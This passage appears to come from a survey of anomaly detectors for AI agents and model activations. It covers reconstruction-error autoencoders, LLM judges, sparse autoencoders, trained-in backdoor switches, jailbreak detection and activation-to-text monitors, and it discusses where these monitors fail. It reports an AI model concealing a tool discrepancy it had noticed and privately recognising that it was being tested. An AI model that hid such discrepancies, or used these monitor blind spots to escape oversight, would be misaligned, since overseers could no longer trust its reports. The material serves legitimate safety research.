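On a balanced validation set, the reconstruction loss alone gave an F1 of 0.75, the contrastive loss alone gave 0.82, and the two together gave 0.92. Flagging everything would give 0.67 on such a set, so the reconstruction loss alone was only modestly better than that baseline. All three results may be slightly too high because the same validation set was used for tuning.

The task probably helps so much because a step like the telecom assistant's search for new applications is wrong only in relation to the user's request. If a user asks for something harmful and the agent draws up a competent plan for it, the contrastive part may not flag the plan, because it matches the task.

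### Comparison with language-model judges

Advani also asked four language models to judge the plans. The first three columns of figures cover the synthetic faults and the good plans. The next two give detection rates on outside collections of failed runs.

| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | RAS-Eval | Who&When | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
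| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |

Trajectory Guard was about as accurate as the better judges and at least 17 times faster. Without a graphics processor, it took 161 milliseconds and was only about three and a half times faster than the fastest judge. Three of the four judges date from 2024, so the accuracy comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model could do.

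Judges can also do much worse than this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment on runs that had only appeared to succeed, in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies had an AUROC above 0.65. The paper's own judge result, on different data, fits the same pattern.

### The false positive rate behind the F1

Advani doesn't report a false positive rate, but the other figures imply that it is about 5 to 6%. A detection rate of 0.91 on 836 faulty plans means about 761 true alerts. At a precision of 0.94, there must also be about 49 false alerts, which is 4.9% of 1,000 good plans. If the test had equal numbers of good and faulty plans, the same precision and detection rate would imply 5.8%. By collection, the rate is roughly 9% for Galileo and 4% for AgentAlign.

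If one plan in 10,000 were faulty, Trajectory Guard would catch 91 of the 100 faulty plans in a million and flag between 49,000 and 58,000 good ones. Only about one alert in 500 to 650 would be true, compared with 94 in 100 on the test set. This is the same spatial bias found in the malware studies. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, addresses it by recalculating precision for assumed shares of harmful messages of 1%, 5% and 10%. It also gives a cautious estimate using the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false positive rate, since a small test with no false alarms would otherwise give a precision of 100%.

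A stricter threshold than the one Advani tuned for F1 would reduce the false alarms, but the published figures don't show how many faults it would still catch. The detector might still be useful at its current threshold as the first stage of a cascade.

### Where the faulty plans came from

Of the 4,822 faulty trajectories in the full test set, 3,802 came from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 184 from Who&When, a set of failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither source supplied any normal runs. A detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate on both, so Trajectory Guard's rates of 0.86 and 0.92 are hard to interpret. Trajectory Guard was also not trained on runs from either source. Some of these runs may have scored high because their format differed from the training data, just as a harmless app from a Chinese store might score high on a detector trained on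 Google Play.

GPT-5 made the remaining 836 by inserting one to three bad steps into good plans. Advani acknowledges that relying on a model's idea of a mistake risks circularity. Inserting steps also makes a plan longer. In both examples that Advani prints, the faulty version has two more steps than the original. A rule that counted steps might have had some success, as a packet count did on Kitsune's Mirai recording, but the comparison does not include one.

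### Long plans and missing steps

Reconstruction error also rises with the length of a plan, even if every step is sensible. Each step is a list of 384 numbers, and the encoder compresses the whole plan into a code of 128 numbers. The compression ratio is 12 to 1 for a plan of four steps and 120 to 1 for a plan of 40, so the longer plan loses more detail. Advani found that precision fell on plans of more than ten steps. F1 was 0.96 for plans of two to five steps and 0.87 for plans of eleven or more.

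An alternative is to score each step of a run separately and use the highest score. This avoids averaging the error across steps and compressing the whole run into one code. However, longer runs then have more chances to cause a false alarm, as do users who send more messages.

Some failures are omissions, which leave no abnormal step to score. For example, an agent that handles refunds might skip the customer's identity check but carry out every other step normally. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because the remaining text and tool use look ordinary.

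### Teams of agents

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) applies autoencoders to groups of agents that work together, for example to plan a trip. One autoencoder rebuilds 35 statistics about each agent's work, such as running time, token use and failed tool calls. A second rebuilds embeddings of what the agents write. A third rebuilds the compressed codes from the first two, and its error is the combined anomaly score.

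They simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested on 100 normal and 100 faulty runs. The table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o as a judge.

| Failure | Autoencoder, detection rate | Autoencoder, false positive rate | Judge, detection rate | Judge, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
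| Malicious instructions in the prompt | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False documents in the agents' database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

The autoencoder did best on the malicious web page, which lured an agent into following one link after another. This made the length and rhythm of the run unusual, and the detector scored those features. It did worst on the false documents, where it flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones. The autoencoder that used only text flagged 71% of the faulty runs there and 28% of the normal ones, so adding the run statistics made detection worse. Biased answers were also difficult to detect, and Solomon and colleagues suggest that this is because biased and unbiased runs look alike.

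Averaged over all the attacks, the false positive rate was 26.7% and the detection rate was 76.8%. If one run in 10,000 were faulty, about one alert in 3,500 would be correct. A language model that reviewed the flagged runs removed around 60% of the false positives, which would still leave a false positive rate of about 11%.

Solomon and colleagues also measured how well the detector works after an application changes. Rewording one agent's description in the trip planner raised the false positive rate only from 25% to 27%, but giving the agents a new tool for checking the weather raised the rate to 89%. The detector still caught every faulty run, but only because it was flagging almost everything. Retraining took about an hour on an ordinary processor, though it would first require a fresh set of normal runs that use the new tool.

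### Mistakes that look normal

Most of the faults in these tests were planted, but *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) collects mistakes that agents made by themselves. Teams of agents worked through simulated escape rooms, where they had to pick the real clue out of several fakes, solve a maths or coding problem, convert the units and adjust an instrument. Every task had a known answer, so a program could label each action as right or wrong. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and got 19.7% of 17,180 actions wrong.

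A plain autoencoder trained only on correct actions had an AUROC of 0.511, indistinguishable from random scoring. However, when Ma and colleagues flagged as many actions as there were errors, about 30% of the flags were correct, compared with a base rate of about 20%. Errors such as wrong sums are hard to detect this way because they look much like correct ones, particularly in an embedding of everything the agents have written so far.

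DOMINANT, an autoencoder that reconstructs each agent's attributes and a graph of which agents send messages to which, scored higher, at 0.702. Two other detectors based on interactions between agents scored below 0.5, so using a graph does not always help. XGBoost, a classifier trained on labelled errors, scored highest, at 0.878. It used the same kind of features as the plain autoencoder, so those features did contain information about the errors. The autoencoder was trained only on benign examples, so it could not learn which deviations mattered. Part of XGBoost's lead may come from learning which kinds of action fail most often, since their failure rates ranged from 0.5% to 43%.

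### A spacecraft with faults

The states of reinforcement-learning agents are easier input for an autoencoder because they are short lists of numbers. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The agent's state has eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. They fitted the detectors to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps. Then, a third of the way through new runs, they introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine and delayed readings.

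They compared each faulty moment with the same moment of a clean run, because some scores rise towards the end of a landing even when nothing is wrong. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 without this precaution and 0.539 with it. The autoencoder had a mean AUROC of 0.705, fifth of the eight detectors, and was not the best at detecting any fault. To catch 95% of the faulty moments, it would have had to flag an average of 67% of the clean ones, though this varied from 3% to 95% depending on the fault. On average, its alarm came 130 steps after the fault began.

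The best ranking score, 0.874, came from a set of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. This method suits faults in which each state is plausible but doesn't follow from what the agent just did. Yet this detector was the slowest to raise an alarm, at 272 steps, because its threshold was the highest score on any held-out clean step. In many runs its score never reached that threshold. All these results come from one game and one trained agent.

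### Learning from labelled errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained on both correct and faulty runs instead of benign runs alone. They took correct runs from a public collection, corrupted one step in each, and had a language model continue from the error so that the rest of the run stayed consistent with it. The errors included faulty reasoning, pointless loops and continuing a task already finished or impossible. With the originals, this gave 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify runs as correct or faulty and identify the first bad step.

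TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a detection rate of 82.5%, which on a balanced test implies a false positive rate of roughly 17%. That is higher than Trajectory Guard's rate, but the faults were different and probably harder to spot, so the figures don't show which detector is better. TrajAD also identified the exact error in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the same model without the extra training. Knowing the exact error would be much more useful to a reviewer than a single reconstruction error for the whole run.

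Liu and colleagues also trained their detector without any tasks set in simulated physical environments. It detected errors in those tasks almost as well as when they were included in training (an F1 of 83.1% compared with 83.8%), but it was worse at locating the errors exactly (38.3% compared with 52.5%). The detector had still been trained on the same kinds of error in other settings, so this test doesn't show how it would handle a harm that nobody had listed.

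Labelled runs from real agent systems are harder to obtain than corrupted copies. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), which looks for failures that produce no error message, assembled labelled sets of 4,275 and 894 data points from two systems. None of these agent studies reports a trial on live traffic from a deployed AI system. Their false positive rates therefore come from normal runs that researchers chose or generated, and runs from real users may vary much more.

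### Perplexity

For plain text, a language model can provide a score without any autoencoder. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Like reconstruction error, perplexity is low for text that resembles the training data and high for garbled or unfamiliar text. DeepLog, the detector used in the power-grid trial, applies the same idea to log entries.

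Perplexity is also an average, so a single bad token barely changes it, just as a single bad step barely changes averaged embeddings. Suppose a reply about a child's medicine has 200 tokens, and the model gives the correct dose a probability of 0.5 and the tenfold dose a probability of 0.01. If everything else stays the same, the reply with the tenfold dose has a perplexity only 2% higher. Ordinary differences in wording would easily change perplexity by more than that. Scoring each reply by its least likely token instead would bring back the problem of long runs, because names and figures are often hard to predict even when they are correct.

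Text from a language model poses a further difficulty because the model mostly writes text to which it assigns high probability. Its mistakes therefore tend to be fluent, and a similar model used as a monitor will probably assign them high probability too. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared perplexity with factual accuracy in generated texts on scientific topics and found no correlation. Several texts with low perplexity were factually poor, and some with high perplexity were accurate. Models trained with a technique that protects personal data often wrote text with lower perplexity than an ordinary model did, but they were less factually accurate.

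## Scoring the internal activations of AI systems

A fluent falsehood looks like ordinary text, but the activations of the model that wrote it may be unusual. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The reply looks normal, but when the researchers translated the model's activations into text, they found references to deception and to an incorrect result at the point where the model gave its answer.

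Written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Scoring activations helps only if the model processes harmful cases differently from normal ones. If it has learned a wrong dose as a fact, it may produce that dose the same way it produces a correct one, and both the text and the activations would look normal.

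### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who apply autoencoders to activations mostly use sparse ones, which have no bottleneck. The sparse autoencoder that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features. With that much room, the network could simply copy its input. A penalty on active features prevents this. Training minimises

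$$\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $x$ is the activation, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and each column of $D$ is the direction that one feature contributes. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. The network therefore learns to build each activation from a small selection of them, and a person can often name what a feature stands for.

The penalty causes some error. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and an activation of length 10 lies exactly along one feature's direction. The total $(10-z)^2 + 2z$ is lowest at $z = 9$, which leaves an error of 1 even though the input is familiar. Other designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

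Error also comes from whatever the features fail to capture, which was once a large part of the activations. Bushnaq (2024) reported in a forum thread, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that when researchers replaced a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

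Variation in the reconstruction error on ordinary inputs hurts an anomaly score more than a high average does, because an engineer can raise the threshold to account for the average. If ordinary errors average 20 with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 25 stands out, but with a standard deviation of 10 it does not. Some of this variation probably comes from harmless concepts that were too rare in training to get their own feature.

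Sparse autoencoders can also reconstruct unusual activations too well. A familiar feature at 20 times its normal strength may still reconstruct with little error, much like the input (100,100) in the diagonal example. A new combination of familiar features may also reconstruct with little error. This is a reason to check which features are active as well as the error.

### Misspelled stories and Shakespeare

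Suresh and colleagues expected unusual inputs to cause a larger reconstruction error, more active features, or both. To know which inputs were unusual, they trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, then tested text in which a chosen share of the words had one typo each. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active at the sixth of eight layers than with clean text.

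Their anomaly score, which they call the energy score, combines the error with the rarity of the active features:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples in which feature $i$ is active. A feature with a strength of 1 adds 6.9 to the score if it is active in one training example in 1,000, and nothing if it is active in half of them.

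They compared this score with entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average normal one, relative to how much normal activations vary in that direction. These are the AUROCs for telling text with typos from clean text.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
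| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Suresh and colleagues say that the error often rises on unusual text, but they give no detection result for the error alone. The error may contribute little to the energy score. If $s$ and the error above it in the first term are on the same scale, that term is about 1 for a typical clean activation. The average score on clean text was 528, so nearly all of it would come from the features.

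With a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, the detector flagged 99.8% of the texts with typos in 80% of their words and 2.3% of the clean texts. At three standard deviations, it flagged 88.6% of the texts with typos and 0.2% of the clean ones. A false positive rate of 0.2% would mean 20,000 false alerts a day in the hypothetical service with 10 million daily outputs. Most harmful outputs would also be harder to spot than text with that many typos.

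The small model had also not been trained on Shakespeare, whose work averaged a score of 600. Stories with typos in half of their words averaged 569, and modern poems 558. A detector of unfamiliar text should rank them this way, but a monitor for harm that used these scores would raise false alarms on Shakespeare.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs may still be worthwhile, because models make more mistakes on them. Typos in only 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 67% to 51%. But the energy score separated clean from misspelled stories less well on Llama than on the small model. Suresh and colleagues think this is because Llama's training data was much more varied and probably contained many typos, so fewer inputs would be unusual to it.

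They also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Of 9,938 such prompts, 4,571 succeeded on Llama. The successful ones activated more features at the last token of the prompt. A one-class support vector machine that used only the number of additional features flagged 67% of the successful jailbreaks and 32% of the failed ones. All of these prompts were attacks, so the test doesn't show how many ordinary requests the detector would flag.

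### Similar codes instead of small errors

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activations, then use only the encoders to detect anomalies. Their method, SAID, therefore has no reconstruction error to score.

SAID uses image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each category, it averages the codes of the training images. It then compares a new image's code with the average for the category that the classifier predicts, using cosine similarity, which depends on the pattern of active features and not on their overall strength. For example, the codes (3,4,0) and (6,8,0) have a similarity of 1, while (3,4,0) and (0,0,5) have a similarity of 0. SAID averages the similarity over several layers and flags the image if the average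 is low.

On a vision transformer, a recent type of image classifier, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 across eight collections of foreign images, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven rival methods. On ResNet-50, an older design, SAID's lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893. Results varied widely between collections. With the vision transformer, SAID's AUROC was 0.986 for handwritten digits and 0.726 for SSB-Hard, the most difficult collection. At a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, SAID missed 26% of foreign images on average and 84% of those in SSB-Hard.

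The most informative layer also varied. Blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs were easier to spot in earlier layers, while some unfamiliar subjects were easier to spot in the last layer. Averaging over layers avoids having to know what kind of anomaly to expect.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested their score only on images, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a chatbot. An image classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of categories, each with its own average code, but conversations have no such list.

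### A switch trained into the model

Johnston and colleagues ran a broader test on language models, training in faults so that they knew what a detector should find. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. Each prompt contained a character's name. The models were trained to answer correctly if the name belonged to an "Alice-like" group and to follow a faulty rule if it belonged to a "Bob-like" group.

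The original version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each group and tested their detectors on names absent from the detectors' training data. With this change, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral improved on only one task and often did much worse. The original results probably depended partly on the names, much as the Drebin classifier had learned to recognise Google Play's web address.

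The detectors were trained on easy questions with Alice-like names and tested on hard questions with names from both groups. Even the normal test items therefore differed from the training data, which makes this test closer to real use than most of the malware tests.

Most of the detectors measure distance, and none uses reconstruction error. One is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

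where $\mu$ is the average normal activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how normal activations vary. Unlike a linear autoencoder's error, this distance grows in every direction, so it doesn't suffer from out-of-bounds reconstruction. Another detector, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded an activation's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. A third counts the sparse autoencoder features that were never active on the trusted questions.

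Some detectors apply these distances to attributions instead of activations. An attribution estimates how much replacing part of the model's activations, for example with their average, would change its odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". Attributions therefore leave out information that was present in the activations but didn't affect the answer.

The table shows the AUROC of four detectors on six of the tasks, with scores combined across layers. "Outlier" stands for the local outlier factor.

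| Task | Mistral, outlier on activations | Mistral, outlier on attributions | Llama, outlier on activations | Llama, new features | Llama learned the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Population | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.50 | No |
| Language inference | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.50 | No |
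| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.46 | No |

On Mistral, results varied most for language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The local outlier factor was close to chance on activations and nearly perfect on attributions. The Mahalanobis distance also did well on attributions, at 0.91. But on sentiment, the attribution detectors did worse than chance. Someone with only normal data could not have known which detector to choose for each task.

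Llama never learned to behave differently for the two groups of names in the last three tasks, so we can't infer much about the detectors from its near-chance results there. Without these tasks, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC on Llama rises from 0.74 to 0.86, compared with 0.82 on Mistral. The population task is more worrying because Llama did learn to behave differently, yet no detector had an AUROC above about 0.62, even on its best layer.

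Adding a sparse autoencoder made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results from counting new features correlated at 0.99 with those from the plain Mahalanobis distance. Attributions gave more independent information, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply joining them to the activations did not improve detection.

The detectors in this test also flagged right answers. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors flagged those cases about as well as the ones where it gives a wrong one. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 when the two rules agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. The designers of mechanistic anomaly detection want this, since a right answer reached for the wrong reason can be a warning. But a reviewer who checked only the answer would see the flag as a false positive.

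Johnston and colleagues got better results when the detector could also learn from the unlabelled test data. One such method, which gives more weight to directions in which the new data vary more than the trusted data, averaged 0.94 on Mistral. A company could use this kind of method to search past traffic, but it would not catch the first case as it happened. Anomalies were also common in the test data, which made the extra variation easier to find. The researchers conclude that these techniques may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and tests.

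### What labelled examples add

A detector trained only on normal activations has to treat every direction as potentially important. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a certain harm shifts one of them by 3. The squared Mahalanobis distance of normal activations has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. The harm raises the mean by only 9, so the detector's AUROC is about 0.53. A probe trained on labelled examples of the harm could learn to use only the shifted coordinate, which would give it an AUROC of about 0.98.

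Johnston and colleagues found results consistent with this. They divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total variance, and no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. The ratio in the example is about 0.002.

If a new harm shifts a different coordinate, the probe performs at chance, and the distance is only slightly better, with an AUROC still at 0.53. But if the new harm shifts 100 coordinates by 3 each, the squared distance rises by 900, and the detector is almost perfect without having seen an example. Benign-only training therefore makes most sense for harms that disturb much of the model's processing. Labeled examples are more useful for detecting a small change in a known direction.

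In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons in open models to detect harmful text, without training a detector. They chose the neurons by examining what activates each one and what it contributes to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The method needs no labelled examples, but the user still has to know what harm to look for.

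Classifiers trained on labeled data can also miss many attacks. Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for screening prompts, flagged only 48% of the jailbreak attempts that Suresh and colleagues used. They report no false positive rate on ordinary prompts for either Prompt Guard or their own one-class detector, so it isn't clear which is better.

Probes and distance detectors depend on one model's internal coordinates. A company that replaces the model can keep a text monitor and adjust its threshold, but will usually have to retrain an activation monitor.

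### Turning activations into text

Lindsey reports that Anthropic has begun to run another kind of activation monitor in production, based on tools that translate activations into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

At least one of Anthropic's published tools for this purpose is an autoencoder. In the natural language autoencoder by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the code is a few paragraphs of English. One copy of the language model receives an activation and describes it. A second copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from, produces a reconstruction from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a low squared error. Anthropic explains that nobody can check directly whether a description is right, so the company counts it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

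Other tools produce readable output without this training. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, extended by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, identifies the concepts that a model represents at a given layer. It uses averaged Jacobians, which are tables of how much small changes in one set of numbers affect another. *LatentQA* uses question-answer pairs to train a language model to answer questions about activations. A monitor using any of these tools would act on the words they produce and would not need a reconstruction error.

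The natural language autoencoder's reconstruction error could be used as an anomaly score, but it is large even on ordinary text. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated leave between 20% and 40% of the variance in activations unexplained.

The text is more informative than a reconstruction error because it can suggest a cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the reply began, the descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An anomaly score could have flagged the same replies but would not have pointed to the translated prompts.

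The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often correct than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim from a description usually raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

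In a test closer to monitoring, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, translated the activations into descriptions and had a grader check these for such signs. One positive description was enough to flag a transcript. They found signs more often in safety tests than in real use, including in tests where the model almost never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary work in Claude Code, the method flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.
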